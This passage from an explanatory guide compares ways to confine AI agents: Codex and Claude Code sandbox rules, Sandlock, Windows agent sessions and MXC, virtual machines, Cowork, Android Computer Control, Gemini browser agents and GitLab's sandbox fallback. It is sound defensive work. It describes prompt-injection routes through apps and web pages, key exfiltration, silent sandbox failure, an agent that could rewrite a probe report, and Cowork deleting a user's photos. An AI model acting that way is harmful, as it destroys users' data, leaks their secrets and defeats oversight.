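Broad read access also makes theft harder to notice. When commands can read only permitted folders, the kernel refuses an attempt to open a login key stored elsewhere, and the user may see an error. With broad access, the attempt succeeds, so someone who relies on refusals as a warning gets none unless the agent tries to send the key to a site that is not on the allowlist.

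Claude Code has the same weakness. Its commands can also read most of the disk by default, so the safety of the user's keys depends partly on how the user answers prompts about new sites.

### Rules for sorting photographs

Someone sorting photographs can avoid this compromise with the following Codex profile, which lets commands work in Pictures but blocks their access to the tax records and login keys. The profile assumes that the user has some photographed documents in a subfolder called Scans.

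```toml
default_permissions = "sort-photos"

[permissions.sort-photos.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/Pictures" = "write"
"~/Pictures/Scans" = "deny"

[permissions.sort-photos.network]
enabled = false
```

- `default_permissions` tells Codex to use the profile called "sort-photos".
- The first heading in square brackets introduces the file rules.
- `":root" = "deny"` refuses reading and writing everywhere on the disk. The next lines make exceptions, because Codex gives a specific rule precedence over a broader one.
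- `":minimal" = "read"` lets commands read the system files that common programs need. If the photo-sorting program is somewhere unusual, the user may have to add its folder.
- `"~/Pictures" = "write"` lets commands read, create, rename and delete files in Pictures. The `~` stands for the user's home folder.
- `"~/Pictures/Scans" = "deny"` closes the subfolder with the documents again.
- The second heading introduces the network rules, and `enabled = false` keeps the network closed.

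If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of these rules, which may leave the tax records readable. OpenAI labels the profiles a beta feature, so their format could change.

Claude Code needs different rules for the same job:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
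    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/Pictures"]
    }
  }
}
```

The first three settings turn on the sandbox, stop Claude Code from continuing without it and disable retries outside it. The last two block reading in the home folder and make an exception for Pictures. Commands can change files in the folder where Claude Code starts, so the user should start it in Pictures.

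Anthropic says that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`, so permission to read Pictures may override a rule against reading Scans. Moving the scanned documents out of Pictures is safer. The user also needs a separate rule to stop the built-in Read tool from opening the tax records, and has to refuse any prompt to contact a new website.

Neither set of rules protects the photographs themselves from a sorting mistake. Codex's "write" permission includes deleting, and Codex has no setting that lets the agent move a photograph but not delete it.

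### Sandlock

Sandlock, the Linux sandbox that Wang and Zheng designed, can capture a command's changes in a separate layer, so the original files stay unchanged unless the user applies them. While the command runs, it reads files as though its changes had already been made to the originals. When it finishes, the user can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. Someone sorting photographs could check the new folders before accepting them, but would still have to notice if a few pictures were missing from thousands.

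Before a command starts, Sandlock gives fixed rules, such as which folders the command may read, to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them. Other rules depend on what the command does while running, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out for the command.

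The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. This prevents a program from showing the supervisor a permitted address and then swapping it for another before the kernel reads it. Sandlock also looks up each permitted site's IP address at the start and keeps using it, so an attacker can't later redirect the connection by pointing the site's name to a different address. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule reliably, it refuses the action.

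The supervisor also makes it possible to withdraw network access after a package is installed and before it is tested, because it can detect which program is starting. Wang and Zheng warn against using a program's name as a security check, because hostile code can rename a forbidden program or reproduce what it does. The name is useful only as a signal to change the limits the kernel enforces.

In tests on a six-core Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a very short command, for a total of about 6. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker. An agent that ran 30 such commands a minute would spend less than a fifth of a second of each minute on them with Sandlock, compared with nearly eight seconds if it started a new Docker container each time. The difference would be smaller if the agent reused one container.

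In a longer test with Redis, a database program, Sandlock handled 75,200 write requests a second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox. Docker reached about 76% of the speed without a sandbox. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle network messages, a short exchange took 55 microseconds, up from 20. This delay hardly matters for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each reply from its model.

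Sandlock also passed all ten checks of its rules, including attempts to read a forbidden folder and contact a forbidden address. The checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but none involved an attacker trying to escape. Sandlock requires a recent version of Linux, so it cannot run on most people's laptops.

Like every sandbox described in this section, Sandlock relies on the kernel it shares with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that kernel could let a command escape. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from the attacks Sandlock is meant to stop, and recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code on a system that several customers share. Anthropic also recommends a virtual machine when the user needs the isolation of a separate kernel.

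## Giving the agent its own session or virtual machine

Process limits suit an agent that works by running commands. An agent that uses apps by clicking and typing also needs a desktop. If it shares the user's desktop, it can see every open window and may type into the wrong one. Session isolation avoids this by giving the agent its own user account and desktop on the same operating system. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, also gives the agent a separate kernel.

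### The Windows agent workspace

Windows lets several people stay logged in to one PC, each in a session with its own desktop, clipboard and running programs. The Windows agent workspace gives an agent its own session. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced it as an experimental feature for Copilot Actions, an agent that operates apps by clicking, typing and scrolling.

The user turns on the experimental agent features in Settings. Windows then creates a standard account (one without administrator rights) for the agent. The agent's apps run under that account while the user keeps working on their own desktop.

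Windows controls access to files through access control lists, which specify the accounts that may open or change each file. The user can share a folder with the agent much as they would with a relative who has an account on the same PC, and can withdraw the permission later. Microsoft says each agent has its own account, so sharing a folder with one doesn't give the others access. But the preview's default permissions were broad, covering the known folders and anything that every account on the PC can open.

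A separate account also makes the agent's work easier to trace, as with Codex's sandbox accounts. If the PC logs deletions, an administrator can tell whether the agent or the user deleted a file.

Microsoft says users can follow the agent's progress, approve sensitive steps and take over at any time. But the agent works in a workspace with its own desktop, so users have to remember to check on it. If it were moving their own pointer while they wrote a letter, they might notice without checking.

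The agent and the user still share a kernel, as they do under process limits. Microsoft promises to treat the workspace as a security boundary and fix weaknesses in it. It also says the workspace is more efficient for common operations than Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual machine that Wiesen rejected for Codex, but gives no figures.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

The workspace is one fixed arrangement, but Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit Microsoft announced in June 2026, lets developers choose among several types of isolation. The developer writes one policy listing the files, network connections and screen functions the agent may use, and picks a type of isolation to enforce it. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommended process isolation for coding agents, which have to respond quickly, and session isolation for long jobs and for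 agents that need a desktop.

The first release couldn't provide that desktop. It supported only non-interactive sessions, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported, so an agent could run background jobs under its own account but couldn't operate apps on a screen. Microsoft labelled session isolation experimental on the project's page and warned developers not to treat any MXC policy as a security boundary yet. Some policies that MXC generated allowed too much, and on Windows MXC could not yet enforce a list of forbidden paths.

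MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Sessions now have their own desktop and clipboard, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. These sessions work only on Windows, while process isolation also works on macOS and Linux. MXC can also run an agent in a Linux container on Windows or, experimentally, in a small virtual machine.

None of this protects an agent unless its developer builds MXC into the product. Microsoft lists GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and Codex as supporting it, and Claude Code is due to follow. The user may also have to turn it on. In the GitHub Copilot app, for example, they select "Sandbox new sessions" for each project, as ilsoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains.

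On Windows, MXC's process isolation builds on AppContainer, which Wiesen had rejected because a coding agent can't declare in advance what it will need. MXC partly addresses this problem by recording the forbidden actions an agent attempts, which it blocks in learning mode and allows in permissive mode. A developer can run typical jobs, see what the agent tried to reach, and adjust the policy. Permissive mode is unsuitable for an agent that reads untrusted material, because MXC doesn't enforce its limits in that mode.

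These records exist only for process isolation on Windows, so a developer who moves an agent into a session to separate it more fully from the user loses a useful source of information about what the agent attempts. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft left some administrator tools for later, including both the company-wide identity system that distinguishes an agent's activity from an employee's and central management of the policies.

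It is also unclear how far to trust the boundary. Microsoft removed its warning the day before the stable release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, says that no isolation method changed at that point, though Microsoft's documentation now describes enforcement of forbidden paths on Windows. The notes recommend treating MXC as a guard against accidents rather than against a determined attacker.

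The protection a policy gives also varies by operating system. On a Mac, for example, MXC can't limit an agent to named websites unless the developer adds a proxy.

### What the hypervisor separates

A program under process limits sends its system calls to the host's kernel, which is large and has many places where an attacker might find a flaw. In a virtual machine, those calls go to a second kernel inside the simulated computer. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, gives it part of the host's memory and simulates its disk and network card. Hostile code that takes over the second kernel controls only the simulated computer. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw in the hypervisor or the devices it simulates.

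In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) bases the security of his sandbox on this design and notes that Amazon and other cloud companies use it to run code they don't trust. He considers containers weaker but doesn't say the same of Seatbelt, because that comparison depends on which attacks the user expects and how well each product implements its boundary.

A microVM is a virtual machine reduced to its essential parts so that it starts faster and uses less memory. MXC's documentation, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, claims that one of its experimental microVMs starts running code in about 100 milliseconds and occupies about 100 MB, though the fast start works only on Windows. If those figures hold in ordinary use, they remove much of Cursor's stated reason for rejecting virtual machines on the Mac, but MXC doesn't yet offer a microVM there.

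### How shared folders reopen a path to the host

A new virtual machine contains none of the user's files. The user can copy files in and copy the results out, but most products instead share a folder from the host, which then appears inside the virtual machine. Any changes the agent makes there affect the real files. If it deletes a photograph, the photograph disappears from the laptop, even though the hypervisor is working as intended.

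An attack can also leave the virtual machine through a shared folder, without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. This happens if the developer's own tools later run an altered Git hook or copy of Prettier from that folder on the host.

Sharing the folder as read-only prevents both problems, but then the agent needs somewhere else to put its work. Someone sorting photographs could share Pictures as read-only and add an empty folder that the agent may change. The agent would copy each photograph into the new folder under the right year, and the originals would stay unchanged. This takes twice the disk space, and the user still has to check the copies before deleting anything.

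Other conveniences connect the agent's environment to the user's. With a shared clipboard, the agent may be able to read a password the user has just copied. Port forwarding lets the user's normal browser open a website the agent is building, but a hostile agent could use it to serve the user a malicious page.

A virtual machine doesn't limit network access by itself. Unless someone adds rules that restrict its connections, an agent inside can send everything in a shared folder to a stranger.

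### Local and cloud sessions in Claude Cowork

Cowork, the Anthropic agent that deleted Davidov's family photographs, used to run on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says sessions now run in the cloud by default. Local sessions remain for existing desktop installations, but on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks the user started on the device before 6 October 2026.

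A local Cowork session puts only part of the agent inside a virtual machine. Shell commands and any code that Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine with its own network filter. The harness runs directly on the laptop, as do the tools that read and change files in folders the user has connected, the tool that fetches web pages, and any local MCP servers. Cowork's own permission rules, rather than the hypervisor, govern these tools. A malicious local MCP server would already be running on the laptop, so it would not have to escape from the virtual machine.

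If the virtual machine can't start, Cowork reports "workspace unavailable" for commands and code, but its file and web tools still work. A user could easily take that message to mean that the agent can no longer access their files.

In a cloud session, the harness and the code run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach private addresses, such as those of other devices on the user's home network, and all its traffic passes through a proxy that it can't change. The long-term credentials for connected services, such as an email account, stay outside the sandbox.

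The agent can still reach the laptop if a job requires it. It sends a request to the Claude Desktop app, which checks the user's permissions and opens only the folders they have connected. A connected folder therefore works much like a shared one, and an agent running in the cloud could delete the original files on the laptop if it has permission to change the folder. When the app is offline, the agent loses access to the laptop.

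Cloud sessions protect the rest of the laptop better, but they send more of the user's data off it. A script in a local session can read the date of every photograph without any picture leaving the laptop, whereas in a cloud session Anthropic's servers process every local file the agent opens. Neither arrangement suits a company that relies on security software on its employees' computers, because that software can't monitor activity in the local virtual machine or the cloud.

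Security software on the device can sometimes monitor activity inside an isolated environment. Microsoft's, for example, can report process, file and network activity from inside Linux containers on Windows, according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026).

### SideKernel

SideKernel, which Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, runs all of Claude Code, including the file tools that Cowork leaves outside, in a microVM on a Mac. The user opens a terminal in the project folder and types `sclaude`. SideKernel then starts a temporary virtual machine with a small Linux system, shares the project folder with it and launches Claude Code inside it.

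If Claude needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it runs a command to ask for it, and the user approves or refuses in a window outside the virtual machine. The user's Claude login also stays outside, and a small proxy on the Mac adds it to each request sent to Anthropic.

The user can cut the network with the command `sk-net on`, and restoring it requires approval. Only api.anthropic.com stays reachable, because Claude needs it to work, so this may leave open the same route out as Cowork's allowlist did. SideKernel can't yet make exceptions for other sites, such as a package repository.

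Prasakis accepted some risks to make the sandbox convenient. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder, and SideKernel forwards ports automatically. SideKernel also keeps no log of the files the agent changes, the programs it starts or the addresses it contacts, so a user who looks away from the terminal has few records to check afterwards.

He tested SideKernel's features but not its speed. The test had 23 tasks, such as pasting a screenshot into the agent's session or keeping an installed package after a restart. A product passed if it had a documented way to do the task, however awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other microVM products passed 12. SideKernel did better at sharing files, while Docker did better at controlling the network and was the only product that listed the sites the agent had contacted.

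Prasakis chose the tasks and scored his own product, which he acknowledges as a source of bias. The score measures convenience, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis chose those tasks after an online survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Twenty-six of the 68 (38.2%) said they currently used an isolation environment for their agents, seven (10.3%) said they had stopped and 35 (51.5%) said they had never used one.

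The sample is small and unusual. Prasakis recruited people through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at his university, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He expects the true share to be considerably lower, which seems likely for the share of people who install a separate sandbox.

But the survey may have missed some people whose agents were already confined. Seven of the 35 who had never used an isolation environment said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Counting them as confined would bring the total to just under half. Some of the 26 people who used Codex may also have had its sandbox running without thinking of it as one. The survey is therefore better evidence about the use of separate sandboxing tools than about confinement in general.

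Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Respondents could give more than one reason. Six of the seven who had stopped using a sandbox said the security wasn't worth the effort.

The 33 current and former users complained most often about setting up their tools and logins again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow. Makers who want more people to use virtual machines would probably gain more from easier set-up than from a faster start.

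### Choosing between them

The table compares the four kinds of separation as they stood in late 2026.

| | Process limits | Separate session | Local virtual machine | Cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | A flaw in the shared kernel can expose the whole computer | The same weakness, but the agent can't reach the user's desktop or clipboard | A separate kernel protects the host, apart from shared folders and other connections | The agent is on another computer, but can reach any folder the user connects |
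| Speed | Very little delay, at about 5 milliseconds a command in Sandlock's tests | Lighter than a full virtual machine, according to Microsoft | Slower to start and heavier on memory, though microVMs reduce both costs | No load on the device, but files have to cross the internet |
| Compatibility | The user's own tools and project | Windows apps, though the agent may need its own logins | Often Linux only, so a Mac developer can't test Mac apps there | Web services and uploaded files work well, but programs on the device may be out of reach |
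| Set-up effort | Low if the agent includes a sandbox, higher for custom rules | Low if the agent's developer supports it, otherwise high | Often the highest, unless the product copies the user's tools and settings | Low when the provider runs the machine |

Process limits suit everyday programming in a project the developer trusts. The agent runs many short commands and needs the developer's tools, so delays or missing programs would be a constant nuisance.

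A separate session suits an agent that has to operate Windows apps for a long time, such as one copying figures from hundreds of invoices into an accounting program. The user can keep working without competing with the agent for the pointer. A separate session is a poor choice for running code from strangers, because it still shares a kernel with the user's session.

Having an agent try out an unfamiliar package calls for a local virtual machine. The developer can give the agent a copy of the project, keep all login keys outside the virtual machine and delete it afterwards. A local virtual machine also suits large or private files that a script can process without passing their contents to the model.

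A cloud machine suits work that needs few local files, such as gathering information from websites for a report. It also suits companies that run many agents. Microsoft sells these companies Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent a cloud PC that the customer manages and can discard if an attacker takes it over.

When an agent sorts photographs, the type of separation matters less than which photographs it can change. Using simple process limits to confine the agent to a copy of the Pictures folder protects the originals better than running it on a cloud machine with permission to change the folder itself.

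## Limiting the agent to chosen apps on a phone or in a browser

An agent on a phone can do many jobs without reading files or running commands, because it can use apps much as the phone's owner does. It looks at the screen, taps a button and looks again. It can therefore be confined by a list of the apps or web pages it may see and operate. A phone agent usually works in apps where the user has already signed in, so it acts as the user, whereas an agent with its own Windows session may need its own logins.

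### How Android runs a session

An early Google prototype recorded the phone's main screen and sent taps to it. As Android Authority pointed out in *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), this kept the phone busy while the agent worked, and an incoming call could disrupt the job. Android's Computer Control framework avoids both problems by running apps on a second screen that exists only in software. Google's developer guide, *Android Computer Control*, describes the steps, and blogger utzcoz's *android intelligent os core modules* (2026) adds details from Android's source code.

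To start a session, an assistant app such as Google's Gemini must have a permission called `ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL`, which Android reserves for assistants installed by the phone's manufacturer. The user can't grant this permission to an agent from another company.

The assistant then asks Android for a session and names up to six apps to use one after another. Android allows one active session at a time. Before the session starts, Android shows a dialog asking the user to let the assistant operate those apps. According to utzcoz, the dialog has protection against apps that try to trick the user into tapping "Allow". The user's consent covers the whole app, so someone who allows a café's app so the agent can buy one cup of tea also lets the agent use the rest of the app.

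If the user agrees, Android creates the virtual display in the background, with a virtual touchscreen and keyboard, and the assistant opens the first app there. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out what to do next, sends a tap, a swipe or some text, and then takes another screenshot.

In the March 2026 code that utzcoz examined, Android waits two seconds after a tap, or three after opening an app, before it reports that the screen has settled. An assistant that waits for this signal can make at most 30 taps a minute, which is slow enough for a person to follow.

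In the pre-release code that Android Authority studied, the phone had to be unlocked when a job started, but the assistant could request that the virtual display keep working after the phone locked. The job could then continue without the user watching.

The session ends when the assistant closes it, when the assistant's process stops or when Android terminates it. The assistant can also hand the app over to the user, for example to confirm a payment. Ending a session doesn't reverse what the agent did in the app, so an unfinished order may stay in the basket.

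### How strict the app limit is

Android's developers wrote three versions of the app limit, which Ramin describes in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a change to Android's source code:

- The strict version lets the session show only the apps that the assistant named.
- The relaxed version adds every app that has no icon for the user to open it with. Such apps usually do a job for other apps.
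- With neither version switched on, the session can show almost anything on the phone. The assistant still can't start an app it didn't name, but a link inside a permitted app might open one.

All three versions block the part of Android that handles permission requests. If a food app asks for microphone access, the agent can't tap "Allow" for the user.

Google promises in *Android's Agentic Future* that Gemini can access only the apps the user allows "and not the rest of your device". Only the strict version fully limits Gemini this way, but Google's guide doesn't specify which version phones use.

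### Which apps and phones it works with

Google also limits the agent to a list of target apps that it sends to phones from its servers. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list for the stable version of Android 17 on 12 November 2026, and another 20 only on a test version. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, which proves who made the app, so an imitation of the Uber app would not qualify.

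The feature began in March 2026 with six apps for food and rides, and by July Google said it supported more than 40. The list grew by eight apps in the two days before Siddiqui published. Users can't add to it. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy. A listed app may still not work, as Siddiqui found with Microsoft Word and Outlook.

Google launched the feature in the United States and South Korea and announced its expansion to the UK, India and Japan in November. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Task Automation arriva a 134 app, da Uber a Excel*, it works on the Pixel 10 and 11, Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and latest folding phones, and one Motorola model, but is not yet available in the European Union.

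### What the user can do during a task

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes three controls. "View progress" shows the virtual display live, "Take control" lets the user operate the app there, and "Stop task" ends the task. While Gemini is working, Android keeps a notification at the top of the screen that the user can't dismiss.

The picture is a copy of the virtual display. In the design that Android Authority described, this lets the user resize the window without resizing the display itself. Resizing the display could make the app restart and break the automation.

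Gemini may also pause on its own and tell the user to take control when a task requires entering a password or payment details, creating an account or completing a transaction. It is meant to ask for confirmation before actions such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address.

Google calls monitoring by the user the most important protection against the risks of letting Gemini carry out tasks on Android, and it holds the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. But Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) promotes the same feature as "leaving you free to keep using your phone", and someone who is using their phone for other things is not monitoring the task. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) watched Gemini work, mainly because the feature was new to him.

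Users can set the permission to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". Singh couldn't find a setting to turn on the feature, although Google's documentation describes one. He had to ask Gemini to do something in a supported app, and a small permission window then appeared, once for each app. Google has promised separate settings for each app, and a history of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the past 24 hours. That history would help users notice a forgotten session, but a list of apps wouldn't show which address the agent had entered.

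### What Google receives

The app runs on the phone, but Google uses the cloud to process what happens on the virtual display, as 9to5Google reported in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. Users could easily miss this because Google's help page calls the display an "on-device virtual phone environment".

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that the screenshots can include any information visible in the app. In a food app, that could mean the user's address and past orders. If the Keep activity setting is on, Google uses the screenshots to improve its services, and trained reviewers look at them. Google keeps reviewed chats and related data for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

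With Keep activity off, Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to train its models. Human reviewers may still help check them for safety. Whether the setting is on or off, a user who leaves Gemini working in the background sees less of its work than Google does.

### Ordering food

Siddiqui tested the feature by asking Gemini to order a dish from a nearby restaurant on Zomato. Gemini opened the app, got past a screen about dark mode and searched for the restaurant. It found the dish, chose the right portion size and put it in the basket, along with a free dessert. It then stopped and prompted him to pay.

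During an order like this, the strict app limit would keep the agent out of the photo library and the user's banking app. Hostile text in a menu couldn't change that, because Android enforces the limit outside the model. The limit doesn't protect the data the agent works with inside the food app, which normally includes the user's account, home address, order history and saved payment method. The agent needs much of this data to do its job. For example, when Singh asked Gemini to repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier, it had to find the old order.

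A food app can also contain all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. It holds private data, displays text from restaurants, reviewers and drivers, and has a chat function that can send messages out. Google warns that malicious instructions inside an app could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages.

Android can't easily enforce a rule against paying, because the framework receives each tap as a position on the screen, so a tap that opens the menu looks the same as one that places the order. The model or the harness has to recognise the checkout page from a screenshot, and either could get it wrong. Singh writes that Gemini won't make the final payment. Google says only that Gemini is "designed to" require confirmation, and it lists buying something without permission among the possible mistakes. Siddiqui's order did stop at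 the right point, but it was an ordinary order, and nobody was trying to trick the agent.

Users who want a firmer limit can remove their saved card from the app or choose a payment method that requires a fingerprint. The agent can tap the screen, but it can't supply a fingerprint or a card number it has never seen.

Paying in person also gives the user a chance to check the order. They will probably notice the wrong dish or a strange total but may not reread their own address. Checking the basket also won't reveal a message the agent has already sent to the driver.

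The boundary also restricts which apps the agent can use, but not what data it can reach through them. If the user has let the food app read their photos so they can add pictures to reviews, the agent may be able to see those photos through the app.

### Requests that bypass the screen

The app limit applies to a Computer Control session, and Gemini has other ways to reach a phone's contents. One is AppFunctions, an Android feature that lets an app offer particular functions for an assistant to call directly. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) gives the example of a Galaxy S26 user who asks Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung's Gallery app. Gemini shows the pictures in its own app and can then text them to a friend.

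The same assistant can therefore use another route to reach the photo library that is off limits during a food order. utzcoz found no connection between the two features in Android's code, which suggests that a session's app list doesn't affect these calls. Gemini also operates an app through the screen only when it has no direct connection to that app.

Direct calls can limit an agent much more tightly than a screen session can. For example, a gallery app could offer a function that finds photographs but none that deletes them. Google tells developers in *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas the assistant is in control with Computer Control.

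But the user can't watch a direct call as it happens, because nothing appears on screen. Android instead keeps a record for seven days of which assistant called which app, and when. Policies set by an employer's administrator also apply to AppFunctions. In March 2026, utzcoz found no equivalent for Computer Control. According to Google's help page, people can't use screen automation with a work or school account.

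### Browser agents

Limiting an agent to chosen apps does little if it works in a browser, because one browser may be signed in to the user's bank, email and shops. The agent's maker can give it a separate browser or let it work only on certain pages in the user's own browser, and Google does both.

Gemini Agent uses a remote browser, separate from the one on the user's device. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the remote browser starts without the user's sign-ins, so the agent can compare hotel prices but can't see the user's bookings. If the job requires an account, the user opens the remote browser, takes control, types the password on the website and hands control back. This keeps the password out of the chat, but the agent can then use the account.

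Google saves the remote browser's cookies, small pieces of data that keep a user signed in to a site, for use in later sessions. Someone who signs in to an airline account one month and an email account the next may therefore give the agent access to both during a third task. Google may delete the cookies automatically, and users can delete them at any time. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't remove them, because Google stores the remote browser's data separately.

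For sensitive pages, Google relies mainly on Gemini to recognise risky actions. Gemini may ask the user to take over to enter a password or payment details, and it should ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes data, buys something or submits a form. Codex has network allowlists, but Google's help page describes no similar list of permitted or blocked sites, so in practice users limit the agent by choosing where to sign in. Google advises users to be especially watchful when the agent is signed in to a site with sensitive information.

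Disconnecting an account from Gemini removes only the agent's direct connection to it. Google warns that the agent may still use a disconnected Gmail account in the remote browser if the user asks it to.

The remote browser also gives other people more to see. Gemini Agent works only with the Keep activity setting on, which lets reviewers use people's activity to improve Google's services. If a user shares the chat through a public link, anyone with the link can see screenshots of what the agent did in the browser. Google also advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline when one runs may be unable to stop it.

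Gemini in Chrome works in the user's own browser. According to Google, it reads the current tab and any others the user has shared with it, and the user can stop sharing a tab. This is convenient because the user is already signed in, but it means the agent starts with access to those pages that the user of a remote browser would have to grant. If the agent can follow a link to another site, it may be signed in there too.

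The user also has trouble checking what the agent has read. Google says that some of the page content Gemini uses might not be visible to the user. That hidden content could include hostile instructions. Google logs the page content temporarily but doesn't show it in the user's Gemini activity.

A fresh remote browser is better for reading unfamiliar sites, such as when comparing hotels, because it has no signed-in accounts for a hostile page to misuse. It is also reasonable for ordering food, provided the user signs in only to the food site and deletes the browser's data afterwards. The agent could still change the delivery address, but it couldn't open the user's email. The user's own browser makes more sense for a short job they watch on a site they trust, such as filling in a long form.

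Signing in to GitLab or sharing a GitLab tab lets the agent do anything the user's account can do there. This is broader than the access Christodorescu and colleagues had in mind for an agent commenting on a single issue.

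## Testing that the boundary holds

The user can check whether the operating system enforces the rules in the settings file by asking the agent to try a few harmless things that those rules forbid. This takes a few minutes and is best done before the agent's first real job.

### Four commands to try

On the laptop from the earlier examples, the agent may change files in Pictures but may not read the user's other personal files or use the network. To test these limits, the user first creates a text file in Documents, next to the tax records, and types a made-up phrase into it. The phrase should not be a real secret because, if the agent manages to read the file, the phrase goes to the model's provider with the rest of the command's output.

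The user then asks the agent to run the commands below, one at a time. On macOS and Linux, `touch` creates an empty file, `cat` prints a file and `curl` fetches a web page.

| Command | Expected result | What a different result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| `touch ~/Pictures/boundary-test` | An empty file appears in Pictures | The rules are too strict or the agent's commands don't work at all, so refusals elsewhere prove little |
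| `touch ~/Desktop/boundary-test` | An error such as "Operation not permitted" or "Read-only file system", and no new file on the desktop | The sandbox is off, the command ran outside it, or the agent may change a larger area than the user intended |
| `cat ~/Documents/dummy-secret.txt` | A permission error, or "No such file or directory" if the sandbox hides the folder | Commands can read the user's personal files, as they can under the default settings of Codex and Claude Code |
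| `curl https://example.com` | A connection error, a refusal from the proxy, or a request for permission, which the user declines | The network is open, or an earlier approval covers the site |

If the last three commands all succeed, the sandbox probably isn't running. If only `cat` succeeds, the sandbox is probably running but needs a stricter rule on reading.

The user should first run the same commands in an ordinary terminal, where all four should work, because a misspelled file name or a dropped Wi-Fi connection could otherwise look like a successful block. The user should then delete the test files.

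The agent should run the test commands itself. Anthropic warns that commands users type at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. If Claude offers to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, the user should decline. The model might also refuse to open a file called "dummy-secret" because the request looks suspicious, in which case the user still doesn't know whether the operating system would have blocked the command.

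For the same reason, the user should read the error message rather than the agent's summary of it, and check the desktop for the test file. *sandbox-probe*, a free tool from the security consultancy ControlPlane, searches much more widely and lists what a program inside the sandbox can reach. But a coding agent has to run the tool itself, and ControlPlane says the tool doesn't yet guard against an agent that rewrites the report.

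The test should use the same approval settings as the real job. Claude Code usually prompts the user before connecting to a new site, but in the mode that skips approval prompts, it allows the connection unless the user has turned on a setting called `strictAllowlist`. A test in the normal mode therefore doesn't check the network limit that applies when the agent is left working overnight without prompts.

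In a virtual machine or under a separate account, `~` is the agent's own home folder, so a new file on "the desktop" there may be harmless. A better test is to check which of the host's folders the agent can see and try the commands on those.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

An agent can keep running when its sandbox fails to start. The work may go more smoothly, since nothing blocks the agent's commands. Many people knowingly use agents without a sandbox, but someone who doesn't know their sandbox has failed may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

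GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how the Duo Agent Platform confines agents on build servers, the machines that automatically assemble and test software. The platform uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can also confine all of Claude Code on a laptop. The runtime must be installed in the software image that the job uses, and the job needs permission to create Linux namespaces. If either condition fails, GitLab by default runs the agent without the sandbox.

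If GitLab lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, it runs the agent's command directly and writes a warning in the job's log that it "can't create sandbox (insufficient privileges)". The network rules then no longer apply, so the agent can contact any address the build server can reach. GitLab notes in a guide to checking these rules that a flow, meaning one of the agent's automated jobs, "can run fine and still be unprotected". The settings page still shows the administrator's allowlist unchanged.

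GitLab chose this behaviour so that a missing component wouldn't stop everyone's work. This helps a company with hundreds of automated jobs, but it relies on somebody reading the warning, and people have little reason to open the log of a job that succeeded.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it's on, a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable, and the reason appears in the log. The owner of a top-level group can apply the setting to every project in the group, and individual projects can't turn it off. GitLab acknowledges that it can't guarantee isolation, because it only checks that the job contains a command called `srt`, the runtime's name. A project that supplies its own image or setup script decides which program has that name. For jobs that may run without a sandbox, GitLab therefore suggests a firewall around the build server,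 which works even if the sandbox doesn't start.

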